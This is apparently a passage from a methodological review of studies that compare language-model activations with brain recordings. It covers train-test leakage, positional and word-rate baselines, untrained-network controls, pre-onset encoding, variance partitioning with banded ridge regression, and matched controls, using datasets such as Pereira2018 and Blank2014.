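Nakagi and colleagues studied how networks change during training and focused on the layers that changed most. This choice favours dramatic results, although they found similar patterns in the surrounding layers.

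### Significance tests for slow signals

Even with a whole film held out, predictions and recordings can correlate by chance. Both change slowly, so the test data contain fewer independent samples than scans. A common test shuffles the recorded responses many times and counts how often a shuffled version correlates with the predictions as strongly as the real one does. But shuffling single scans destroys the autocorrelation, which makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. For the two unrelated series of 100 samples in the previous section, chance correlations had a standard deviation of 0.21, but a test that shuffles single samples would put it at about 0.10.

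A block permutation test cuts the recording into blocks and shuffles their order, leaving each block intact. The blocks should be longer than the period over which the noise stays correlated. Longer blocks preserve more of the autocorrelation but leave fewer possible orders. With 100 samples in blocks of 20, there are only 120 orders, so the p-value can't be below 1/120. That is too large for a study that has to correct for testing thousands of voxels. Nakagi and colleagues used a test of this kind for each voxel, with more than two hours of test data.

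Another method shifts the series of responses by a random amount and moves the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. This keeps the autocorrelation except at the join. Very small shifts hardly change the series, so the researcher should leave them out. The method also assumes that the recording's statistical properties stay the same throughout, which isn't true if there is a steady drift or a strong response at the start of a story.

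Blocks also help when comparing models. Autocorrelated errors make the test of whether GPT2-XL improves on a baseline too lenient, so Hadidi and colleagues repeated the test after averaging the errors within each passage, sentence or 20-second stretch of a story. This cut the number of data points from 627 to 168 for voxels with data from both parts of Pereira2018, from 416 to 52 for Fedorenko2016, and from 1,317 to 138 for Blank2014.

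The units that a statistical test treats as independent also limit how far its result generalises. Parra trained five networks from different random starting points on each type of text and treated the networks as the independent units. A significant difference therefore suggests that the result would recur with newly trained networks, but not necessarily with new readers.

### Schrimpf and colleagues' claims under contiguous splits

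Hadidi and colleagues found that leakage raises scores by different amounts, so it can distort comparisons between layers or models. They scored each layer of GPT2-XL with both shuffled and contiguous splits and correlated the two sets of scores. A positive correlation means that the same layers tend to do well under both splits.

| Dataset | Last token | Average over tokens | Sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
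| Pereira2018 | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Blank2014 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

In Pereira2018, the ranking of layers roughly reversed when the split changed. Early and late layers did best under shuffled splits, and middle layers did best under contiguous ones. A researcher who uses a shuffled split to pick the best layer is therefore likely to study one that predicts new passages relatively badly. The ranking was more stable in Fedorenko2016, where leakage was also less severe.

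Hadidi and colleagues then compared 44 language models from four classes, including 36 models from the original study. Unidirectional transformers, such as GPT-2, process each token using only the text before it, while bidirectional transformers also use the text after it. Recurrent networks process one token at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier ones. Static embeddings, such as GloVe, give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The first three classes are contextual, meaning their activations for a word depend on the surrounding text.

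Schrimpf and colleagues found that unidirectional transformers, particularly the GPT-2 family, predicted the brain best. But Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, and found that unidirectional transformers had no consistent lead over bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks on any dataset. They also confirmed that static embeddings score below every contextual model on all three datasets.

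The advantage of unidirectional transformers over bidirectional ones also depended on using the last token, a bias that a better split would not have corrected. On Pereira2018 with contiguous splits, the unidirectional model did significantly better in 51.1% of pairwise comparisons when both models used the last token, but in fewer than 10% when they used the average or the sum of the tokens. The last token of each sentence is a full stop. In a unidirectional model, it is the only token whose activations can reflect the whole sentence, whereas in a bidirectional model every token's can. This may be why the full stop represents the sentence poorly in bidirectional models.

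The most influential claim was that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues reused the next-word scores from the original study, so only the brain scores changed. With contiguous splits, the correlation between the two scores was significant on every dataset when they included the static embeddings, but not on any dataset among the 34 contextual models alone, whichever way they combined the tokens. With shuffled splits, the correlation among contextual models was significant in 6 of 12 cases.

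The failure to find a link among 34 models is informative because the tests were one-sided and uncorrected, so any correlation above about 0.29 would have counted as significant. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported an average of 0.44. A weaker link could still exist. When Hadidi and colleagues looked at each class of transformer separately, they found one significant correlation, among unidirectional models on Pereira2018 with the last token. With so many tests, this could easily be chance.

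Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that models which did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. This held under shuffled splits for every pair of datasets and every way of combining tokens, but in only one of nine cases under contiguous splits and without the static embeddings. The datasets may have agreed partly because the same kind of leakage affected all of them, in which case their agreement supports the ranking of models less than it normally would.

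### Replies, and results on other data

Shuffled splits have the advantage of covering more of the range of meanings in the training data. According to Hadidi and colleagues, Kauf and colleagues made this argument in a 2024 study that used shuffled splits on Pereira2018. If a researcher holds out every passage about musical instruments, the regression has to predict responses to a topic absent from its training data, and it may fail even if the network represents that topic well. Hadidi and colleagues reply that their own splits hold out whole passages while keeping every topic in the training data. This answers the objection for Pereira2018, but it requires a dataset with several passages per topic.

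Shuffling is also less widespread than the original study's influence might suggest. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 encoding studies of language that used other brain datasets, and only one had shuffled its samples. Most of the studies that did shuffle reused the three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies that shuffled in total, and of these only Kauf and colleagues clearly reported it. Some of the others linked brain scores to various model abilities, such as world knowledge in instruction-tuned models. Those links may be real, but they need retesting with contiguous splits.

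On larger datasets with longer, more natural stories, researchers often find that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the three datasets they analysed. They also note that small, noisy datasets make overfitting more likely in large models, even with a ridge penalty. Larger models tend to be better at predicting the next word, so overfitting could have hidden a real link between next-word prediction and brain prediction.

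Model size also makes the positive results harder to interpret. Binhuraib and colleagues found that larger models in the Pythia family, a series of language models trained on the same text, generally predicted responses to the held-out story better. But larger models usually have more units per layer, which gives the regression more features. When AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Pythia models with equal numbers of units, size did not reliably predict the brain score.

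AlKhamissi and colleagues also scored 34 training snapshots of each of eight Pythia models on five brain datasets. Brain scores stayed near their starting level for about the first 128 million tokens, climbed steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off, although training continued to about 300 billion. The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores was strong up to about 2 billion tokens, then weakened.

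This fits the results of Hadidi and colleagues, who found a link only when they included static embeddings. In both studies, next-word prediction separates models that capture little about language in context from those that capture a lot, but it ranks the better models poorly. This may be partly statistical, since brain scores that have levelled off leave little variation to explain.

Nakagi and colleagues' results also count against a steady relationship. In their film data, brain scores rose sharply after roughly 1 to 10 billion training tokens, fell until about 300 billion, and then recovered slightly. Their main curves come from one participant and from the layers with the largest changes, so it is less certain how large the dip is than that it exists.

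*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tests the role of prediction by comparing layers instead of models. If prediction explained the match with the brain, surprisal, which measures how unlikely each word is under the model's predictions, should produce a similar pattern of scores across layers. It did not in any of the three languages studied, even though the models' activations predicted brain activity in all three.

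## Baselines built from position, word rate and untrained networks

Even with a contiguous split, if a pattern recurs in every passage or story, a model can learn it from the training passages and apply it to the test passage. For example, a voxel may respond more strongly to the last sentence of a passage than to the first, whatever the passage is about. Any feature that reflects a sentence's position in the passage will then predict part of the response.

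Suppose a voxel's responses to two training passages of three sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 4. An unpenalised regression with one feature per sentence position predicts the average training response at each position, which gives predictions of 1, 2.5 and 3.5. If the responses to a held-out passage are 1, 2 and 4, the squared errors add up to 0.5. Predicting the training mean of 2.33 for every sentence gives squared errors that add up to 4.67, so R² is 0.89. The regression can predict the held-out passage because the position features are the same in every passage. OASM, the baseline that only represents which samples are neighbours in time, would score zero on the same data, because the weights it fits to one passage don't apply to another.

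This isn't leakage. The noise in the held-out passage is independent of the training data, and the score is a fair estimate of how well the model would predict yet another passage. With many training passages, R² approaches

v / (v + σ²)

where v is the variance of the average response across positions and σ² is the variance of everything else. A stricter split won't lower this figure as long as the new passages have the same pattern. To find out whether such a pattern could account for a network's score, the researcher needs a baseline that contains the pattern and no other information about the text.

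### Position and word rate in the three datasets

Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline called PWR from positional signals and word rate (the number of words per sample). Its features vary between datasets because the samples differ.

| Dataset | Positional features | Word rate | PWR's score with contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | One for each of the four sentence positions in a passage, blurred | Words in the sentence | About the same as static embeddings, which score below all contextual models |
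| Fedorenko2016 | A ramp over the eight words of a sentence, and one feature for each word position, blurred | None, since every sample is one word | Similar to contextual models |
| Blank2014 | Ramps over the first scans of a story | Words in the matching 2 seconds of speech | Higher than contextual models |

The features for single positions start as one-hot vectors, with a 1 at the sample's own position and 0 elsewhere. The blur then makes adjacent positions more alike, as in OASM. In Blank2014, each ramp rises by one per scan and then stays constant, for example 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. PWR combines ramps that level off at different scans, so a weighted sum of them can follow almost any curve at the start of a story but is flat afterwards. The longest ramp that Hadidi and colleagues tried lasted 51 scans, or about 100 seconds. They chose the longest ramp's length and the blur's width by test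 score, as they had chosen GPT2-XL's layer.

In an earlier analysis by Feghhi and colleagues, sentence position and length had an R² of 0.013 on the 384-sentence experiment in Pereira2018, compared with 0.032 for GPT2-XL. On the 243-sentence experiment, the figures were 0.031 and 0.037. The five position and length features therefore did 43% as well as GPT2-XL's 1,600 features in the first experiment and 85% as well in the second. Position mattered more in the first and length in the second. On Fedorenko2016, word position alone did about 91% as well as GPT2-XL.

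PWR beat GPT2-XL on Blank2014, but almost any feature with a real relation to the signal could have done the same. Feghhi and colleagues found that with contiguous splits, GPT2-XL predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than the training mean did, after correction for the number of tests.

Brain activity that PWR predicts well isn't necessarily an artefact. In the original study of the Fedorenko2016 recordings, activity in many electrodes rose from word to word, and the researchers interpreted the rise as the construction of the sentence's meaning. Many of the sentences also have a similar grammatical structure, so a word's position gives some information about its role. In the 384-sentence part of Pereira2018, information tends to come in the same order across passages. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the brain responses reflect position itself, content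 that varies with position, or both.

Either way, the score can't support a specific claim about how the brain processes language. If activity rises as the meaning of a sentence builds up, any model with a rising component will predict the rise, including one that only counts words. Evidence that the model and the brain build meaning in a similar way would have to come from differences in activity between sentences at the same word position, which a positional baseline can't predict.

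### The first 100 seconds of a story

In Blank2014, the positional signal is more likely to be an artefact. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) were the first to point out such a signal, in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, which used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. Each story lasted 10 to 15 minutes and had its own scan. In some voxels, the response gradually rose or fell over the first minute. They suggest possible causes: filters that remove slow drift work poorly at the edges of a scan, the scanner's magnetisation takes time to settle, and the brain adapts to the sound.

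These causes are unrelated to the words, but the language models could still predict the drift. For the first 512 tokens of a story, Antonello and colleagues gave the network the whole story so far as context. An input of 64 tokens therefore occurred only near the start of the story, and the activations could reflect this. After 512 tokens, they cut the context back to 256 and let it grow again, so its length no longer identified a single moment.

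The effect lasted up to about 100 seconds into a story and inflated scores by up to 20%. It was mostly confined to areas that process the sounds of speech, such as early auditory cortex, and was strongest for early layers of language models and for speech models. Comparisons between layers or brain areas may therefore be distorted even where the average score hardly changes. The drift also helps a model predict responses to new stories without any similarity between its representations and the brain's. This is a counterexample, from Antonello and colleagues' own data, to their general premise that a model which predicts brain responses to a range of new stimuli must use representations similar to the brain's.

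Their remedy was to leave out the first 100 seconds of each test story when computing the score. They removed much less from the training stories, so the regression could still learn the drift, but predicting it didn't raise the score. This is simple and loses little data when a story lasts 10 to 15 minutes. In Blank2014, where Hadidi and colleagues found similar effects at the start of stories, it would remove about 30% of the data. A positional baseline keeps those scans and can also include word rate, which varies throughout a story and so can't be removed by trimming.

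### How position and length get into the activations

GPT-2 first adds two vectors for each token, one for the token itself and one, called a positional embedding, for its place in the input. In Pereira2018, the network receives each sentence together with the earlier sentences of its passage, so the second sentence might occupy positions 13 to 24 in one passage and 12 to 25 in another. If the researcher sums the activations of each sentence's tokens, the two sums contain almost the same positional embeddings, although the words differ. The sums for second sentences therefore resemble each other, and a regression can use this resemblance to predict the response.

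Positional embeddings don't have to be trained to carry information about position. In an untrained network they are random numbers, but position 13 has the same random numbers in every passage.

Sentence length gets in by a different route, which Feghhi and colleagues traced to a function called GELU inside each layer. GELU multiplies an input x by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Large positive inputs pass through nearly unchanged, and large negative ones end up close to zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero, the outputs have a mean of

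1 / (2√π) ≈ 0.28

After the layer's remaining weights, this positive mean becomes a fixed vector c that is part of every token's activations. For a sentence of n tokens, the summed activations are

s = n c + (the sum of the token-specific parts)

The first term grows in proportion to n. The token-specific parts partly cancel, so in a random network their sum grows only roughly with the square root of n. The summed vector for a 20-token sentence therefore contains twice as much of c as the one for a 10-token sentence, and a linear regression can use this to predict sentence length. Averaging the tokens instead of adding them would divide the first term by n and remove this signal.

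The best layers of untrained GPT2-XL fit this explanation. Feghhi and colleagues created ten networks with different random weights and picked the best layer of each. On the 384-sentence part of Pereira2018, where position matters most, the best layer was the input layer for six of the ten. Positional embeddings are already present there, but the activations haven't yet passed through GELU. On the 243-sentence part, where length matters most, the best layer always came after the input layer, and for nine of the ten networks it was one of the next two.

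Position can also distort comparisons between trained models. GloVe's static vectors contain no positional embeddings, so, as Feghhi and colleagues point out, a contextual model may outperform GloVe on a recording with a ramp simply because it can represent the ramp. Researchers usually attribute such an advantage to the model's processing of words in context.

### What an untrained network controls for

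Researchers can also use the untrained network itself as a baseline for what training adds. Parra lists what it shares with a trained network: the tokenizer (itself trained on text), the positional structure, attention restricted to earlier tokens, a large set of random nonlinear features, and the regression fitted to the brain data. Each token also has its own vector, so the activations reflect which words a sentence contains. The untrained network lacks whatever the weights learn from text, such as which words have similar meanings.

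Parra compared networks trained on English stories with networks trained on code, and also included three untrained networks of the same design. The scores are correlations averaged over all 12 layers.

| Recording | Untrained | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 |

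An English-trained network scores no higher than an untrained network on Fedorenko2016, but nearly twice as high on Pereira2018. If its scores are compared with zero instead, it seems to do well on Fedorenko2016 and poorly on Pereira2018. Parra therefore recommends reporting scores as increments over a matched untrained network.

The increments are uncertain too, because the scores of untrained networks vary with their random weights. Every English-trained network beat every untrained one on Pereira2018 and Tuckute2024, but the differences weren't significant after correction for multiple tests, mainly because there were only three untrained networks. Researchers who report increments need about as many random starts for the baseline as for the trained model.

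### The claim that the architecture is brain-like

Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained GPT2-XL reached about half of the noise ceiling and concluded that the transformer architecture contributes to the match with the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the idea further in a 2024 paper on a small untrained attention network. According to Hadidi and colleagues, that paper attributed the untrained scores to the tokenizer and to attention, and proposed viewing the brain's language system as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder. Both studies used shuffled train-test splits.

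With contiguous splits, PWR predicted brain activity about as well as untrained GPT2-XL on all three datasets, and accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in each. Adding the untrained network to PWR did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel, electrode or brain region. This negative result is stronger than most because the test is biased towards finding an improvement. In the earlier analysis of Pereira2018, fewer than 2% of voxels showed an improvement even before correction for multiple tests, although chance alone could produce up to 5%.

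The architecture contributes to the score in the narrow sense that it determines how position and length get into the activations. But a few hand-made features contribute just as much, and a word count isn't a brain-like computation. The result removes the evidence for the architectural claim in these datasets, though it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The sentences in Tuckute2024 are unconnected and all have six words, so PWR can't predict any differences between them. Parra's untrained networks still reached a correlation of 0.274, probably through the words themselves. Each word has its own random vector, and rare words tend to split into more tokens, so the activations also reflect roughly how common the words are. A nuisance baseline for this dataset would therefore have to include properties such as word frequency and word length. If it matched the untrained networks, the architectural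 claim would lose its support on this dataset too.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Untrained networks are a useful baseline outside brain research too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, or latent, corresponds to one concept the model has learned. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to describe the texts that activate each one. They score each description by how well a language model can use it to tell where the latent is active.

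Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the network before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and either kept or replaced the trained token embeddings.

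In one control, the trained network received fresh random noise for every token, so even the same word had a different vector each time.

For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed close to chance. So a network can score high without learning anything, provided each token has a consistent vector. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

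The latents themselves differed, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word *however*" would be accurate for such a latent and earn a high score, even though it describes the input and nothing the network has learned.

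Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still computes something, and that the autoencoders' latents may describe that computation correctly. Any given word is rare in text, so the input already consists of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A random network may preserve this structure, and may also add some of its own. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that both are possible, but did not determine which happens in the language models.

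Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported that description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap for small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that, when networks processed chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't necessarily appear as rare, separate events in the input. Their result therefore calls for caution about average description scores for language models, but doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. They consider comparison with randomly initialised networks a key sanity check for any interpretability method, and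 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests these autoencoders against random baselines.

The method of randomising the weights also mattered. On standard measures of autoencoder quality, networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained network than the network before training was. Heap and colleagues think this is because redrawing the weights kept the overall size they had reached in training. A researcher who uses only the starting weights as a baseline may therefore mistake an effect of activation scale for an effect of learned features.

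### Brain responses before a word begins

A baseline can also be a signal that replaces the brain recording. This is useful for testing a claim about prediction that Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) made in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They recorded from electrodes on the cortex while people listened to a story, and used GloVe vectors to predict the response to each word. The predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before it. This early effect was stronger for words that were easy to predict from context. Both findings seem to show that the brain activates a representation of a word before the person hears it.

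A simpler explanation for a correlation between a word's features and the brain's response before that word began is that neighbouring words are related. Suppose that a feature of one word correlates at 0.3 with the same feature of the previous word, which in turn correlates at 0.1 with the brain's response to that previous word. If there is no other connection, the later word's feature correlates at 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 with a response that occurred before the later word began, even though the brain was responding only to the word it had heard. Holding out a whole story won't remove this correlation, because word sequences such as "Sherlock Holmes" recur across stories and stories share the same grammar.

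In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with "passive control systems", which contain the stimulus but can't predict anything. They first reproduced both findings in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG) from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Even a vector of random numbers assigned to each word predicted brain activity before the word began.

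They then replaced the brain recordings with the vectors of the words heard at each moment, and in a second test with the sound of the speech. Both findings appeared again. A word's vector predicted the vectors and the sound of earlier words, and predicted them better when the later word was easy to predict. A sound recording can't contain a prediction of the next word, so these results must come from regularities in the language.

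Two proposed corrections did not solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues had removed word pairs that occurred more than once, but arbitrary vectors could still predict the earlier sound. The second correction, residualising, subtracts from each word's vector everything that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector. This removed the relation between neighbouring vectors, but the vectors still predicted the earlier sound. Residualising accounts for only one representation of the previous word, its vector, and the word's sound contains information that this vector doesn't capture linearly. The later word's vector also still identifies that word, so a regression that predicts sound from the vector can learn which sounds tend to come before the word.

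A second MEG dataset, with 27 people and computer-generated speech, gives some further support. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain recordings and the sound, as expected if the brain effect depends on regularities in the stimulus. But this dataset had less than a tenth as much data per person and poorer measurements of the sound, so noise could also explain the absence.

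None of this rules out word prediction in the brain, as Schönmann and colleagues say explicitly. They cite other evidence for prediction, such as longer reading times for unexpected words. In the accompanying commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) likewise says only that the apparent encoding of future words may come from the statistics of language. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) reports that the early effect persists after controlling for correlations between neighbouring words, but concludes that it does not reflect the activation of specific upcoming words.

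Schönmann and colleagues propose using the passive systems as a threshold. If a word's vector predicts earlier brain activity better than it predicts the earlier stimulus, the difference could be evidence of prediction. Their recordings did not pass this test. But a failure is hard to interpret, because brain recordings contain far more noise than a sound file, and noise lowers the score for brain activity even if the brain predicts the next word. They suggest trying the test on less noisy data, such as recordings from electrodes on the cortex.

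## Measuring what a network adds beyond a baseline

Researchers can ask whether a network predicts the responses better than a nuisance baseline, whether adding the network to the baseline improves the predictions, and how much of the network's explained variance the baseline also explains. A network that predicts worse than the baseline can still add to it. Suppose the baseline has an R² of 0.05, the network has 0.04, and a regression on both sets of features has 0.07. The network adds 0.02 to the baseline, and the other 0.02 of its R² is variance that the baseline also explains.

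### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning obtains these amounts from three regressions: one on the baseline's features (B), one on the network's features (N) and one on both (B+N).

| Part | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the network | R²(B+N) − R²(B) | 0.02 |
| Unique to the baseline | R²(B+N) − R²(N) | 0.03 |
| Shared | R²(B) + R²(N) − R²(B+N) | 0.02 |

The shared part can be negative, which the usual drawing of overlapping circles can't show. Suppose a voxel responds only to the topic of a sentence, and the network's only unit is the sum of a topic signal and an unrelated position signal of equal variance. The unit alone gives an R² of 0.5, and position alone gives 0. With both, the regression can subtract the nuisance variable, position, from the unit and recover the topic exactly, so R² is 1. The shared part is then 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

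The word "variance" is also slightly imprecise. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* that variance splits neatly into explained and unexplained parts only for ordinary least squares on the training data. With a penalty, or on test data, the predictions and errors can be correlated. The three parts are differences in how well the regressions predict new data.

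The number of parts grows from 7 for three sets of features to 31 for five, and Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond two or three sets. A simpler procedure is to add the sets in order from simple to complex and record how much each one improves the score. Any variance that two sets share then counts towards the simpler one.

### A separate penalty for each set of features

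The joint regression is harder to fit than the other two, because the baseline may have five features and the network 1,600. Ridge regression applies the same penalty λ to every weight, and a penalty large enough to restrain 1,600 weights can nearly eliminate a small baseline. For a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by

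n / (n + λ)

where n is the number of training samples. With 300 sentences and λ = 3,000, the feature keeps 9% of its weight and explains only about 17% of the variance it could. The joint model then scores too low, which makes the network's unique part look too small. A single penalty can therefore make a baseline seem to account for more of the network's score than it does.

Banded ridge regression gives each set, or band, its own penalty:

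‖y − X_B w_B − X_N w_N‖² + λ_B‖w_B‖² + λ_N‖w_N‖²

The researcher chooses both penalties for each voxel by nested cross-validation. A small λ_B shrinks the baseline weights only slightly, while a large λ_N shrinks the network weights strongly. If one feature set doesn't improve prediction, a very large penalty effectively removes it.

Giving each band its own penalty makes the search larger. With 20 candidate values per penalty, each voxel requires 400 combinations for two bands and 3.2 million for five. Feghhi and colleagues therefore tried up to 1,000 random combinations, after testing every option that dropped one or more bands.

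Some studies split the joint model's accuracy between the bands instead of comparing it with a smaller model. The tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* does this for two descriptions of a film, one of its motion and one of its objects and actions. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares reasoning models with the brains of people learning video games, puts motor activity, time, and the identity of the game and level in separate bands and reports the model's contribution apart from them. This avoids attributing everything the joint regression predicts to the model. However, when two bands contain the same information, the split depends on which of them the regression used. The difference R²(B+N) − R²(B) is stricter because it assigns all the shared variance to the baseline.

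### Regressing the nuisance out first

A researcher can also remove the nuisance with one regression and then work with the residuals, the part the regression didn't predict, instead of fitting both sets together. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey of encoding studies, presents this residual approach and variance partitioning as the two key ways to interpret encoding models.

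The estimate of what a network adds depends on whether the researcher removes the nuisance from the network's features or only from the brain responses. Suppose a network feature and a nuisance feature have a correlation of 0.8 and each have a variance of 1, and a voxel's response equals the network feature exactly. The nuisance explains 0.64 of the response variance and both features together explain all of it, so the network's unique part is 0.36. Removing the nuisance from the network feature also gives 0.36. But if the researcher removes the nuisance only from the response, the unmodified network feature explains 0.13 of the response's original variance, because the feature still contains the nuisance and the response does not.

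Residualising can also remove too much because the regression overfits. An unpenalised regression on 50 nuisance features and 300 training samples removes about a sixth of any signal's variance in those samples, even if the features are random numbers. As with normalisation, the researcher should fit this regression on the training samples alone.

Variance partitioning avoids these choices and shows how large the shared part is. But both methods control only for what a weighted sum of the baseline's features can express. In Pereira2018, for example, sentence length is a single feature, the number of words. If a voxel's response rises with length and then levels off, the baseline can only fit a straight line to it. A network that represents the curve would then appear to explain something beyond the baseline, even though the response depends only on length.

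### Ω and the contribution of GPT2-XL

The measure Ω, which earlier gave the overlap between GPT2-XL and the autocorrelation baseline OASM, expresses the shared part as a percentage of the network's own score:

Ω = 1 − (R²(B+N) − R²(B)) / R²(N)

In their 2024 preprint, Feghhi and colleagues calculated it for Pereira2018 with contiguous splits. Their baseline combined sentence position, sentence length and a static vector for each content word. In the 384-sentence experiment, the group means were 0.0285 for the baseline, 0.0362 for the baseline plus GPT2-XL, and 0.0315 for GPT2-XL alone. GPT2-XL therefore added 0.0077, and

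Ω = 1 − 0.0077 / 0.0315 ≈ 76%

The preprint reports 81.2%, with a standard error of 5.2 points, because it computes Ω for each participant, caps it at 100% and then averages. This average can differ from the Ω computed from group means. Suppose GPT2-XL explains 0.06 in one participant and adds 0.018 to the baseline (Ω = 70%), and explains 0.01 in another and adds 0.001 (Ω = 90%). The average is 80%, but the group means give 73%. Averaging by participant gives equal weight to people whose responses the network barely predicts. The cap can only lower the average, so the gap between 76% and 81.2% must come from this equal weighting.

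Feghhi and colleagues also extended the baseline step by step. The figures below show how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance each version covers.

| Baseline | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| + static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

The word senses distinguish, for example, a computer mouse from the animal. The grammatical features for each sentence are GPT2-XL's activations averaged over 100 new sentences with the same grammar but different content words. Because these features come from GPT2-XL itself, some of the overlap in the last row is built in.

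Word vectors produce the largest increase in the first experiment, but whether they are a nuisance depends on the claim. If the claim is that GPT2-XL and the brain both represent what words mean, the word vectors are part of the evidence. They are a suitable baseline for the narrower claim that the two process words in context in a similar way. In the first version of this baseline, the researchers replaced pronouns with the nouns they refer to, which requires some use of context. They got similar results, 85% and 90%, when they used GloVe vectors and left the pronouns unchanged.

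In 2026, Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three datasets, again with contiguous splits. Adding GloVe to PWR, the position and word-rate baseline, improved predictions only on Pereira2018, so they used PWR alone for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Baseline | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the baseline also explains | Where adding GPT2-XL helped significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
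| Pereira2018 | PWR + GloVe | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | PWR | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | PWR | nearly 100% | no brain regions |

On Pereira2018, the three questions have different answers. In the direct comparison, GPT2-XL had a significantly higher correlation with the recordings than the baseline for two of the three ways of combining tokens. But most of what it explained was shared with the baseline, and few individual voxels showed a clear improvement. Reporting only the first result would give a very different impression from reporting only the last.

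The main results were similar for three other language models: the bidirectional RoBERTa-Large, the recurrent RWKV, and Llama. Such different designs may score about equally well on these datasets because much simpler features can predict most of what the models predict.

Those simpler features also overlap with one another. In Pereira2018, PWR accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what the grammatical features explained. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that this dataset is poorly suited to finding out whether word meaning or grammar drives the match with the brain.

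### Matched controls for three other recordings

A baseline of named nuisance variables covers only the variables the researcher thought of. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) adds controls that keep some general property of the network's features and destroy the rest.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random features, equal in number to the network's | A large set of features can fit many signals |
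| Random features with matched autocorrelation | Both signals change slowly |
| Features shifted in time | Both signals contain slow trends |
| Context restarted at each sentence, or reversed | The words matter, but not the long or ordered context |
| Words shuffled, or blocks shuffled within a story | The content matters, but not its order |
| Layer labels permuted | The choice of layer doesn't matter |

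Jia applied them to eight language models with 82 million to 1.7 billion parameters and three sets of brain recordings. Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG were recorded with electrodes inside the skull, and MEG-MASC with MEG. The main test compared each model with nuisance features, such as word timing, and with the best-scoring matched control.

Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic quantity, 67 passed: 38 in Brain Treebank, 29 in Podcast ECoG and none in MEG-MASC. Jia interprets these as local predictive information, but the evidence is weak. If a model and nine controls were equally good, with independent errors, the model would come first in about 43 combinations, a tenth of the total, by chance. The 67 also depend on very few people, since at most one participant had a positive average in the typical passing combination.

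The participant averages show no general advantage for the language models.

| Dataset | Participants | Model's correlation r | Gain over nuisance baseline | Difference from the strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank | 10 | 0.006 | −0.027 | −0.067 |
| MEG-MASC | 11 | 0.000 | 0.008 | −0.063 |
| Podcast ECoG | 8 | 0.003 | −0.014 | −0.044 |

The intervals for the gains over the nuisance baseline all include zero. In the more detailed tables, only 5,541 of 11,232 scores (49%) were above zero, about what random variation around zero would produce, although Jia describes positive predictions there as widespread.

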